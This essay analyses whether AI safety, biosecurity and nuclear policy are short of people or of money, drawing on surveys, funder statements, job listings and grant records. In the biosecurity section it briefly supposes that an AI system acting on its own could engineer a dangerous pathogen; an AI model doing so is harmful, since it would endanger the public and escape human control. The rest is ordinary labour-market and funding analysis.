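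A large number of applicants doesn't prove that qualified people are plentiful, since most may fall short of the employer's standard. The quality of the second and third choices would be more useful evidence. The shortage had probably ended for some posts by 2018, when 80,000 Hours observed that posts that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell which were best.

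In 2015, 80,000 Hours urged the effective altruism movement to think less about raising money and more about finding people. Two university research centres had won large grants for AI safety but might not be able to fill the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. 80,000 Hours also expected money to grow faster than staff, because Open Philanthropy was granting only tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually give away $8 billion.

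Some readers took this to mean that anyone talented could find useful work. 80,000 Hours tried to correct them in 2018 with a list of nine misconceptions. It named shortages in AI, but almost all were in roles unsuited to beginners: machine-learning researchers who could do field-defining work, people who could run a small non-profit, strategists who could bring order to a new subject, and policy experts who could hold influential government posts.

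The best-known complaint, *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), appeared a few months later. In it, an applicant who had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students described 20 applications that took seven to eight weeks of full-time work and produced no offer. Other catastrophic-risk fields were no easier for this applicant, who spent 40 hours on an unsuccessful application for an early-career biosecurity grant. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interviewed them but decided not to hire anyone, and NTI never replied to an unsolicited inquiry.

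A medical graduate who failed to find work reached the last stage for about five posts, most of them in operations or management, which 80,000 Hours had listed among the shortages. If those employers hired someone else, they had at least two serious candidates. Another job seeker replied that they had spent about 101 hours on applications in 2018 and received three offers, one of them from a research programme that had rejected the medical graduate after the graduate had put in 50 hours of work. These two cases can't show what was typical, and the medical graduate's failure to find work doesn't show that AI safety had enough machine-learning researchers.

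*A naive analysis on if EA is talent constrained* (2020) checked the claim of a talent shortage against actual hiring. Open Philanthropy's hiring round did not seem to fit the claim, but AI policy in the US government did, because one Defense Department centre was reportedly looking for up to 200 people. More recently, a participant in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* asked why funders don't spend more on middle managers and training if organisations can't absorb the people they claim to need. That is the right question to ask about the third organisation.

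### What leaders say a hire is worth

Another approach is to ask employers directly. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, an early survey by the charity 80,000 Hours, asked leaders at 17 organisations how they would trade donations against good staff. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) reports that in the charity's 2017 and 2018 surveys, the median leader said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Critics asked why organisations that valued staff so highly were hiring so few.

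An organisation can value its recent hires highly without trying to hire more people, partly because keeping an employee is different from finding one. A new hiring round takes money and management time, and it may fail. The director may also have a more urgent problem than hiring. If the organisation spends $1 million a year and achieves $10 million worth of good, a hire who adds $1 million worth raises its output by only a tenth. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* also says that the estimates of a hire's value may be wrong.

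The wording inflated the figures too. Leaders had to imagine losing someone for three years, during which that person could not work for anyone else, and they made no allowance for a replacement. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* separated these questions. The research group surveyed 25 people at a meeting of leaders, mostly from organisations that build the effective altruism movement. Their average answers were:

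| What the leaders valued | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the first choice instead of the second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A similar person joining the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The first row is the most relevant to an applicant who would displace a runner-up. The last row covers a whole career, so recruiters who quote it to applicants are citing something much larger than the value of one job. All the figures are rough. Answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so a few very large answers raise the averages. Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and some found these questions too difficult.

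The second row comes closest to the $100,000 test, but an ambiguity could reverse the result. The median leader valued the second-choice candidate for a junior post at $95,000. Rethink Priorities notes that this may be roughly what a hire costs, in which case the second choice is often barely worth employing and there is little shortage of junior staff. But an organisation that leaves a post empty also keeps the salary. If leaders took that into account and wanted $95,000 on top, that candidate is worth $95,000 more than they cost, and the shortage is substantial.

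The leaders also wanted money. Together, their organisations could have used another $86 million over the following year before the extra spending became half as cost-effective as their current spending. The median organisation wanted $5 million. Leadership and strategy received the highest rating of any skill, 6.8 out of 7, and the median leader valued senior staff four to five times as much as junior staff. These answers suggest that the organisations could have grown with more money and more people, provided some of those people could lead.

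### Rejected proposals and scarce grantmakers

A small charity can be short of money because its funder has too few people to assess grant proposals, even if the funder has plenty of money. To the charity, a rejection for this reason looks like a lack of money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) recalls regularly seeing Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund because it had too few grantmakers. According to *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Coefficient Giving's assessments regularly take months.

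Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Hazell made the estimate in 20 minutes and has little confidence in it. The total is 70 to 90 if it includes programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles. Hazell expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or at least $17 to $33 million each if there are 30 to 60 of them.

By this test, the limiting input here is clearly people. Coefficient Giving expected to give around $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from its main backer alone, so another $100,000 would add 0.01 percent. lukeprog thinks a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without them, the money would usually wait another year, so their value is the loss they prevent by avoiding that delay, not the full $30 million. If a year's delay made the grants 10 percent less useful,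 the grantmaker would save the equivalent of $3 million. At 1 percent, they would save $300,000, which is not obviously more than an experienced person could achieve elsewhere. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years will think delay does much more harm.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that the shortage was real. In a comment on lukeprog's post, he named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this approach works.

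lukeprog replied that a good organisation may have a funding gap because it wants a wider range of donors, because its extra work falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because nobody has had time to review its new plans. Coefficient Giving also wants its staff to identify missing projects and recruit founders for them, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications. This explains why it wants more people, but it doesn't fully answer Alexander. A funder that accepted quicker checks or a lower standard could distribute the same money with fewer staff. Hazell believes that AI safety funders have already become less rigorous over the past year.

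Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, compared about 50 grantmakers with perhaps 1,400 people working in AI safety, many of whom work for companies or governments and need no grants. That is about 28 people per grantmaker. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work in the field if they were funded. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and argued that if funders have money but too few projects to spend it on, perhaps some grantmakers should go and run projects.

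Funders know how much money they have, so their statements about it deserve some weight. But Hazell and lukeprog were both encouraging people to become grantmakers, and a funder may know less about groups it won't support. Money can be scarce for those groups even when it is plentiful for the ones a big funder likes. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* estimates that some AI safety groups faced a funding standard 1.5 to 3 times higher in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, and adds that the largest funder could easily miss small new organisations.

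Some beginners become grantmakers. Alexander had understood that the jobs required about six years' experience, but lukeprog named four colleagues whom Coefficient Giving had hired straight from university, during graduate school or soon after it. A reader pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. lukeprog also said that the organisation can take only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers, the same problem the third organisation has. Even so, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, while Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled.

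### What Anthropic's flotation may add

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) reports an estimate that the company's charitable commitments were worth $156 billion at $95 a share, or about $144 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64. The total includes a company fund, shares employees have pledged, and the company's matching contributions. Every $10 change in the share price changes the total by about $16 billion.

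Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable.

Most of this money will take time to arrive. The company hasn't announced a timetable for its fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the founders' shares may stay locked up until November. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable giving accounts with no deadline for paying the money out.

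Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard 2026) reports that anti-poverty and animal welfare groups are also preparing for donations. Even 5 percent of the $144 billion, spread over ten years, would be $720 million a year, nearly three quarters of what Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI work in 2026 from its main backer's money. If each grantmaker directed $17 to $33 million a year, the field would need another 22 to 43 grantmakers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy. 80,000 Hours is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, which is trying to hire grantmakers.

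Suppose a donor gives $1 million a year to the organisation that was short of money. It can now pay 20 researchers, but only 14 suitable people want to work there, so the first $400,000 adds four researchers and the other $600,000 adds none. If it then found six more candidates, it could hire only one of them before it ran out of managers.

Organisations that grow at the same time can run out of candidates sooner than one growing alone. Suppose five organisations are short of money, and the same four candidates would accept a job at any of them. Each director can truthfully tell a donor that $400,000 would pay for four more researchers. But if a donor gives all five that amount, the $2 million adds only four researchers in total, not 20, and the organisations may bid up their pay. Something similar may have happened in the fields 80,000 Hours prioritises. It wrote in 2018 that large funders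 had entered those fields from 2014 onwards, and that demand for certain key people had risen faster than supply.

Organisations can prepare by finding out what would stop them from growing. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, spent months doing this, according to Pollard. Recipients need mobile phones to receive the cash, so it raised investment to supply many more phones. An AI safety organisation may instead need experienced managers, who take years to train. If it waits for funding before training them, it will be unable to spend much of that funding at first, but if it hires earlier, it may have to dismiss people when a donor withdraws a pledge or the share price falls.

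The new money will do the most for junior applicants if it pays for managers as well as entry-level staff. It might also create more jobs per dollar outside AI safety. In nuclear policy, which has lost major funders, $100,000 may still be enough for an organisation to employ someone it already wants to hire.

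## What biosecurity organisations say they lack

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team had given away hundreds of millions of dollars by August 2025 and hoped to give away hundreds of millions more. Its staff say the field has too few people to do the work. But the people they say it lacks are mostly founders, managers and experienced specialists, and many of the jobs that might suit a beginner are in operations.

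### How many people work on the worst biological risks

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst biological catastrophes. In 2026 a colleague, Chris Bakerlee, counted about 160 people working full-time to reduce existential risk from biology. Pivotal, which launched a biodefence fellowship that year, thought fewer than 30 might be working on layered defences, which protect people after prevention has failed.

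These figures cover different work, so they don't show that the field grew by 60 percent in a year. For example, someone who helps DNA manufacturers spot suspicious customers may be reducing existential risk but isn't working on layered defences. It is also unclear whether either Coefficient Giving figure includes borderline cases, such as an accountant at a biosecurity charity.

Pivotal's guess looks low. SecureBio, an American non-profit, has a team building an early-warning system for new pathogens, which is one of the layers. Snyder-Beattie put that team at 10 to 12 people in 2025, and it had hired five more people by June 2026. Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on masks and on cleaning indoor air, is growing towards about 40 staff. Pivotal may have left out many of these people because they work in administration or don't concentrate on the worst cases.

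The three estimates also come from closely connected people. Snyder-Beattie and Bakerlee work on the same team, and that team recommended a grant for Pivotal's fellowship, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026). The figure of about 160 also appears in *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a forum post by someone who advises students on careers, but this probably repeats Bakerlee's count. Funders are well placed to count the people in a small field, but they also want to recruit more of them. Snyder-Beattie answered "Possibly" when the interviewer asked whether he might be biased towards wanting people in his own area.

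Snyder-Beattie said that most individual problems in biosecurity had between two and five people working on them full-time. Bakerlee counted about ten people working on policy for mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

Bakerlee compares the 160 people with more than 200 AI safety organisations, but comparing headcounts is more useful. Marcus Abramovitch's figure of perhaps 1,400 people in AI safety would make that field about nine times as large. If a 1 percent increase in either field's workforce removed the same share of that field's risk, the value of one more person would be proportional to the risk divided by the number of people already working on it. At the midpoints of Ajeya's estimates, this ratio is 0.018 percentage points per person for AI (25 / 1,400) and 0.0125 for biology (2 / 160).

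On these numbers, one more person would do about 40 percent more good in AI safety than in biosecurity. An extra person would do equal good in either field if AI safety had 2,000 people, and more good in biosecurity if AI safety had more than that. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought the figure of 1,400 people in AI safety was too low, so an extra person could do more good in either field.

The case for biosecurity therefore depends heavily on whether its problems are easier to solve. Snyder-Beattie argues that they are. His team has a plan that it thinks could at least halve the risk, while he is much less sure which work on AI will succeed. If an extra worker in biosecurity removed twice the share of the risk that the simple formula assumes, biosecurity would be the better choice even with 1,400 people in AI safety.

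### Coefficient Giving's call for training programmes

In 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for programmes that bring people into biosecurity. Abbey, who announced the funder's interest, thinks biosecurity is probably neglected relative to AI safety at the margin, partly because AI progress will probably make it easier for a malicious person, or an AI system acting on its own, to engineer a dangerous pathogen. This is an informal judgement from the funder's staff, with no published calculation behind it.

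The call focuses on the four defences that Abbey lists, from masks to fast medical treatments. Abbey thinks work on these is less likely to help an attacker than some other biological research. Snyder-Beattie describes the plan as a way to gain time until treatments or vaccines are ready.

He gives the example of a reusable rubber respirator that lets through about one particle in 100. If two people both wear one that also filters exhaled air, only about one particle in 10,000 passes between them. The masks keep for 20 years, so a country could stockpile them in advance. People would still need somewhere safe to take them off. One option is to fill indoor air with propylene glycol vapour, which is used in theatre fog machines and disrupts the membranes of pathogens.

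Much of this work is making, testing, storing and delivering physical things, so Snyder-Beattie wants people from manufacturing and logistics as well as biologists. Abbey suggests that programmes would do well in cities with many biologists or physical engineers relative to programmers, or where politicians are more interested in biosecurity than in AI. Possible locations include Berlin, Brussels, Boston and Washington.

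Abbey wants organisations to run talks, workshops and mentored research projects. These would train more newcomers but would not in themselves create jobs for them. A programme in Brussels that trained 30 people would do what Abbey wants even if only three of them found work in the field.

Abbey could name only one field-building organisation devoted entirely to biosecurity, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in England. By late 2025, the hub had more possible projects than it had time or money for. Coefficient Giving then agreed to support the hub's first full-time employee, who had previously worked as a doctor.

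### The jobs that funders want someone to take

In 2025 Snyder-Beattie wanted a permanent chief executive for a mask-stockpiling project that had an interim head and about three full-time staff. He also wanted grantmakers who could each direct tens of millions of dollars.

Nobody was working full-time on how to supply and distribute glycols, or on whether people could improvise good air filters in an emergency. Snyder-Beattie wanted one person on each problem, and thought both people could end up leading teams. He also wanted researchers to think about medical treatments, where he agreed specialist knowledge would matter more.

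People he tries to recruit often ask who would do the job if they turned it down. He often answers that nobody would, because he knows of no other suitable person. But he has already picked these people out. A new graduate who applies for an advertised post has no reason to assume that they are the only suitable candidate.

Coefficient Giving offers scholarships, fellowships and grants to people who want to move into biosecurity but don't know where to start. Snyder-Beattie says some of the field's leading people entered this way, though he doesn't say how many recipients never found work in the field.

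Bakerlee has listed ten projects that need people, and says the field is especially short of those who can "truly own" one. An owner should check that the project is worth doing, decide how to do it, find specialist help and keep going until it succeeds. Bakerlee's team offers to support promising people with money, introductions and advice, so the field mainly lacks leaders.

Bakerlee's target for the mask project is for at least three countries, with a combined population of 500 million or more, to have enough good masks by the end of 2027 to protect all critical workers for six months. The project's leader would have to either persuade governments to pay or raise the money privately, and also negotiate with manufacturers and arrange storage and delivery. A junior could help by counting the masks a country already has, but the count is of little use until someone is ready to buy more. Coefficient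 Giving already funds ProEquip to do this work in the United States, so the largest gap is in other countries.

Bakerlee also wants a permanent team to test whether DNA manufacturers and AI companies can stop people who want to build a biological weapon. Occasional audits have found worrying weaknesses, but almost nobody tests continuously. The team would work in several countries, coordinate with police and industry, and report its findings without helping attackers. This testing would be a bad choice for an unsupervised beginner. Abbey singles it out as work that may need extra caution, and suggests that people consult Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team first.

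A project on home-made cleanrooms has more work for juniors. If a pathogen persisted in outdoor air, people might have to filter the air in their bedrooms for months. Bakerlee wants published instructions that would let untrained households reduce the particles in a room at least a thousandfold for a week, using materials such as fans, filters and tape. Colleagues have already reduced the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold using only tape and towels.

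A recent engineering graduate could seal a room and measure the particles. The project would probably need someone more experienced to design a trial with ordinary households, check that the air in a sealed room stayed safe to breathe, and persuade emergency managers to adopt the instructions. The graduate could be useful on that person's team but would struggle to replace them.

The project on mirror life may be more open to newcomers. Bakerlee thinks a serious person could become a strong voice on the subject in their own country within months, partly because so few people work on it. The tenth project is to find leaders for the other nine, and Bakerlee hoped to have them all in place by the end of 2026.

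The ten projects on Bakerlee's list would create 30 junior jobs if each found a leader who hired three juniors. MATS alone turned down more than 2,000 applicants for summer 2026. The list is not exhaustive, and successful projects could grow, but biosecurity would have to be much larger to employ a substantial share of the people AI safety rejects.

### What experts outside the funder say

Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts, apparently in 2023. The experts were all at least mid-career and answered anonymously. One called protective equipment "absurdly neglected" and thought Coefficient Giving was spending little on it. Coefficient Giving has supported ProEquip, so the complaint about money is at least partly out of date.

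The experts disagreed about where more people would help. One said that many more people were now working on early detection, and another replied, in effect, that very few did so with catastrophic risks in mind. One expert saw so much activity in checking DNA orders that competition between providers had become acrimonious. Another thought a capable young person could do plenty in that area, because no government had yet made the checks compulsory. In 2026 campaigners were still asking the US Congress to require them.

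One expert suggested that a junior applicant could help a company that makes biological design tools to add safeguards, and record what went wrong. They could also estimate the costs and benefits of an existing disease-surveillance project. Both tasks depend on an organisation willing to take the person on. Another expert warned against working in isolation on many of these problems, because mistakes could cause harm.

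*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different gap, a "near absence of human capital working at the public-private intersection". It summarises a workshop that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, held in March for people from policy, the military, universities and industry. The gap matters because the participants now saw partnerships between government and companies as the main feature of the American response to biological threats.

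Doing this work well probably requires knowing both how officials buy equipment and what would persuade a company to make it, and few graduates know both. The summary doesn't say how many people the country needs or who would pay them, so there may be few jobs despite the need. It also reports that the US government had stood down several biosecurity institutions, including central coordination at the White House. Some officials who lost their posts may now be competing for the remaining jobs.

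### Whether the field is already full

An engineering undergraduate who hoped to build disease sensors was much gloomier about the job market. Every biosecurity listing the student saw on LinkedIn had at least 300 applicants per place. Engineering jobs were scarce, and many were senior. University positions seemed to go mostly to graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, with more openings in molecular biology than in engineering. The student asked whether waiting for more jobs was the only reasonable response.

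These are one student's observations of one website. The student guessed that each post had 50 or more qualified applicants but had no information about their qualifications. In a nearly identical forum post about laboratory and computational biology, the writer reports having heard the same ratio. LinkedIn's totals may include people who clicked a link but never finished an application. Some organisations that work on catastrophic risks advertise jobs through specialist newsletters and job boards, and a LinkedIn search could miss those jobs.

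Even 300 real applications from recent graduates would not help a project that needs someone who has already managed a factory. The student's claim about the lack of entry-level engineering posts is better supported, because the listings at well-known biosecurity organisations follow a similar pattern.

### Who the advertised jobs are for

Organisations ask for long experience when filling their most senior posts. EQL Tech's *Managing Director* (2026) advertises a job at Blueprint Biosecurity supervising six to eight senior staff, for someone who has at least ten years of leadership experience and has managed other managers. Blueprint raised $17.5 million in 2025, so it has money to hire. In an undated listing, *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response*, SecureBio asks for five years' relevant experience, an advanced degree and existing relationships with American health and biosecurity agencies.

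Other posts suit people with a few years of experience. *SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers* (Kaufman, 2026) advertises one job at roughly levels 4 to 5 on Google's scale and another at levels 5 to 6. New graduates usually join Google at level 3. Neither job requires a background in biology. SecureBio also looked for a scientist to work on metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a sample, and closed applications in February. Blueprint Biosecurity wanted up to two researchers to help make indoor air safer.

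The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British policy organisation that works closely with the government, was looking for a manager or senior manager in January. By July it was recruiting a pool of contractors with skills in areas such as disease surveillance, crisis exercises and supply chains. Most new graduates would have little to offer such a pool.

Few of the more junior openings are research posts. Blueprint Biosecurity's Operations Associate would do administrative work, such as keeping internal guides up to date and helping the organisation follow regulations. In July, NTI wanted an executive assistant for its chief executive, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which supports discussion of the risks of mirror life, wanted an operations coordinator. A job like this can give a beginner experience and contacts, but it wouldn't use the skills of someone who has spent a year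 on machine-learning experiments.

The June and July newsletters listed no vacancies at IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva that develops standards and tools for checking DNA orders. IBBIS may still have had some, since two issues can easily miss a listing. But a graduate who decided to work there because the field was "short of people" might have had nothing to apply for that summer.

Recent hires tend to be experienced too. CLTR added an associate director, a senior adviser and a senior policy manager. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team hired two senior programme associates, and Sentinel Bio, another funder, hired a chief of staff, an operations lead and a senior strategy adviser. These organisations can therefore find experienced people, but it isn't clear from the announcements how long the searches took or how many other posts stayed empty.

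Active Site, which studies how AI affects laboratory biology, is an exception. Tessa and Anemone (2026) report in *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* that eight people joined it, including three associate scientists, two fellows and two interns. It runs laboratory experiments, in which juniors can do well-defined tasks under supervision. SecureBio also has a laboratory, and its five hires filled computational and laboratory roles, but the newsletter doesn't give their seniority.

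SecureBio does some of what an employer short of staff would do. It accepts programmers who know no biology, and it offers a $5,000 bonus to anyone who refers a successful candidate for its engineering posts. The referrer gets $150 if SecureBio invites the candidate to a technical interview, and the last $2,200 once the new employee has stayed three months. But the engineers have to work in person near Boston, which excludes many potential applicants.

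SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation in *Building a three day early warning*, so money is not holding this team back at the moment. It plans to use the money to collect more samples and to cut the time from collection to result from fourteen days to three. In June it expected to advertise more posts soon, some of which may be more junior.

### Mentor time in biosecurity

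Biosecurity's training programmes also depend on a small number of experienced people. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, written by someone who has launched and expanded nearly three mentored research programmes, calls mentor availability "the biggest constraint for any program". It also says that the field's main constraint is people. These claims can both be true, since a shortage of experienced staff is also a shortage of mentors, but adding more beginners would not relieve either shortage.

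A biodefence cohort of 20, the minimum Pivotal planned, would need about 17 mentors at MATS's ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor. If fewer than 30 people worked on layered defences, that would be more than half of them. Pivotal can also find mentors among funders, companies and researchers in neighbouring subjects, so the limit is less strict than this suggests. But it lists the supply of mentors for later cohorts as an uncertainty.

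In Franz and Alexanian's interviews, an expert who worked on technology thought young people could find better mentorship in policy. The expert said that biosecurity in the effective altruism movement began as a policy field, turned towards technology between 2020 and 2022, and returned to policy when funding fell. An engineer who wants to test masks may therefore have more trouble finding a supervisor than someone who wants to write about regulation, even though funders are now asking for engineers.

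Newcomers may also need more of a mentor's time than they would in a field that publishes freely. A biosecurity policy researcher who commented on the post about agency complained that much of the field's knowledge is in private documents and chat groups. Some of it has to stay private because it could help an attacker. The researcher had several dozen unfinished drafts of blog posts that might have helped beginners, and now expected to do more good by helping others enter the field than through their own research.

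Biosecurity programmes have started to hire research managers too. *Biosecurity Research Manager*, a London job with an April 2026 deadline, involves giving 8 to 12 fellows feedback on their drafts, methods and plans. It is advertised as a job for early-career professionals, so it is one of the few posts in which someone fairly junior could help the field train more people. A junior manager would still need experts to judge whether a fellow's mask design or detection method was any good.

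The post on agency mostly advises students to bring other people into the field by hosting events, starting campus groups, writing for student newspapers, and persuading professionals in areas such as logistics and government to change careers. Full-time staff have little time for this work, and one experienced recruit could contribute thousands of hours. A student might do more for biosecurity by persuading a factory manager to lead the mask project in another country than by competing for a junior research job.

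## Staffing and funding in nuclear policy and disaster resilience

Funders in nuclear policy can't pay for most of the projects people propose, whereas in biosecurity Coefficient Giving has money and is looking for people to lead projects. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of foundations that choose grants together, picked 12 projects from nearly 500 applications in its first round, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). That is about 2.4 percent, less than half the acceptance rate at MATS, and the applicants were organisations and researchers with a plan already in place.

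Longview Philanthropy, a member of the consortium, says on its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page that the round awarded $5.4 million "from over $68M in promising proposals". At the average award of about $450,000, $68 million would pay for roughly 150 projects. Longview is raising money for its fund, so it has a reason to describe the proposals generously, and some of the rejected plans were presumably bad. But even if only a quarter of that sum deserved support, the good proposals would have cost about three times what the consortium gave out. The number of projects was therefore limited by money rather than by a shortage of applicants.

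The announcement does not include the number of new jobs the 12 projects will create. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, the $5.4 million would pay for 54 years of one person's work, but only if none of it went on travel, equipment or rent. Organisations can also use a grant to keep people they already employ.

### Who employs people in nuclear policy

The recipients of the consortium's grants are fairly representative of employers outside government. They include large think tanks such as the Atlantic Council, which received $680,000 for work on deterrence and keeping crises from escalating. Among the universities funded, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is studying whether inspectors could detect a nuclear warhead in orbit, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison is modelling the effects of a nuclear war. The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, a specialist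 non-profit, will use open sources to estimate how much material China has for weapons.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists communications groups among Carnegie's grant recipients. For example, ReThink Media received $500,000 to help organisations make the case for arms control, and the Outrider Foundation received $300,000 for purposes that include workshops for journalists.

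These employers differ widely in how much work they have for beginners. A junior analyst could gather data for the estimate of China's stocks while someone senior checked the conclusions. Inter Mediate, which received $440,000 to strengthen crisis channels between rival nuclear states such as India and Pakistan, needs people whom officials on both sides will trust. Longview lists three things its fund supports: unofficial talks of this kind, applied research, and preparing technical experts for government posts. So even a large increase in nuclear funding might create few junior jobs if much of it went to unofficial talks.

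Governments and laboratories employ far more people. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* describes retirements and a shortage of mid-career staff in the American nuclear security workforce. That workforce includes guards, sailors and weapons engineers, so its shortages are weak evidence about jobs for policy analysts.

### What MacArthur's exit removed

The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, was for years one of the main sources of money for nuclear work outside government. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its support at $460 million over three decades, and its grants from 2015 to 2020 at $100 million. The grants in those last six years were meant to help end the production of material that states or terrorists could use in weapons and eliminate the stockpiles.

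A 2020 evaluation found that MacArthur's grantees had produced credible policy proposals, kept governments talking to one another, and contributed to small reductions in the production and storage of nuclear material. But the evaluators saw no clear route to an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030, or to a stronger system of nuclear treaties and institutions by 2025. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, the foundation decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding this work. It spent a final $30 million over the next three years.

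Estimates of the resulting gap differ by a factor of four. *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a forum post, says that annual philanthropic funding for nuclear security fell from $50 million to $30 million. This $20 million drop is consistent with Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, which puts MacArthur's grants at around $20 million a year from 2015. Toma (2022) expected a gap of about $5 million a year.

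Toma's $5 million figure accounts for new funders such as Longview, but it starts after 2023, by which time MacArthur had already cut its giving to about $10 million a year. It therefore probably measures only the last part of a decline that began in 2021, and it would not reflect staff cuts made that year. For questions about jobs, the $20 million fall is a better measure of how much funding MacArthur withdrew, while Toma's estimate better indicates how much other donors would have needed to add in 2024.

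MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) shows how much depended on the final grants, which gave ten established organisations a total of $12.8 million. Over three years, that is about $430,000 a year each, enough to employ four researchers at $100,000 a year. The evaluators conducted 62 interviews with grantees, other funders and nuclear experts. Nearly half of the ten organisations had found at least some replacement money, but most of the ten worried about whether they could carry on as before. A couple thought they or the whole field were in crisis, and a couple were confident about the future.

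### What the remaining funders pay for

Carnegie now describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. It has given about $180 million since 1983, or a little over $4 million a year on average. In January 2026 it granted $8.2 million to 20 organisations.

Together, Carnegie's grants and the consortium's $5.4 million come to about $10.7 million. Eight of Carnegie's 20 grants, worth about $3 million, are its share of the consortium's awards, and counting them twice would give $13.6 million. Even if the organisations spent the $10.7 million within a year, that would be only a little over half of what MacArthur alone used to give annually. Coefficient Giving expected to give nearly a hundred times that $10.7 million of its main backer's money to AI work in 2026.

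The consortium has begun to rebuild the field's funding. At its launch it announced up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million over two years from Carnegie Corporation of New York (Carnegie, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025). If the first round came entirely out of the $10.2 million, about $4.8 million remained for later rounds, plus whatever new members contribute. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, has since joined. A second round offers grants of $50,000 to $1 million, with applications due by 29 May 2026 (Open Nuclear Network, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Invites Applications to Address Today’s Nuclear Risks*).

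Other funders are active too. Ploughshares, which has long funded work against nuclear weapons, accepted proposals for its autumn 2026 round until 1 September, according to its *Applying For a Grant*. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, consulted nuclear grantmakers about MacArthur's departure and recommended a small grant, partly to encourage other donors. Founders Pledge later became a founding member of the consortium.

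The kind of funding matters as well as the amount. Organisations could spend much of MacArthur's final funding on whatever they needed, including salaries, whereas the consortium pays for particular projects. Toma argued that large, multi-year commitments allow things that small, restricted grants do not, and training juniors may be one of them. A director with money for one project has good reason to hire someone who already knows the subject, because a beginner might only become useful as the grant runs out.

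Some of Carnegie's money is meant for newcomers. Carnegie gave $400,000 for a programme that teaches nuclear specialists and AI specialists about each other's fields, and $320,000 to a fellowship in peace and security. These grants create paid temporary places, but the people who complete them will still need to find paid jobs afterwards.

### Experienced people and newcomers compete for fewer posts

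The forum post on the funding gap warned that people with decades of experience in nuclear security would no longer find jobs, but gave no count of how many lost theirs. MacArthur's evaluation suggests that newcomers suffered too. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

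MacArthur spent $5.5 million of its final grants on bringing new people, voices and organisations into nuclear policy, and some participants found staff jobs. But the evaluation also reports that the same people have led the field for decades and that newcomers have struggled to establish themselves. A training programme can do little about this if the organisations its graduates hope to join are shrinking.

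When the people who have led an ageing field for decades retire, the budget determines whether younger people can replace them. Suppose an organisation with ten equally paid staff loses 40 percent of its income, the same proportion as the fall from $50 million to $30 million. It can now afford six people. If three retire, it has no vacancies and still has to dismiss one of the remaining seven.

More experienced people may soon be looking for work. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, trains specialists in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Middlebury College, which owns it, voted in August 2025 to end the institute's in-person programmes and is winding down the rest by the end of summer 2027. The Middlebury Campus' *What will it mean to close the Institute* (2025) reports that about 130 faculty and staff in Monterey will lose their jobs. Many of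 them do not work on nuclear weapons, since the institute also teaches subjects such as translation.

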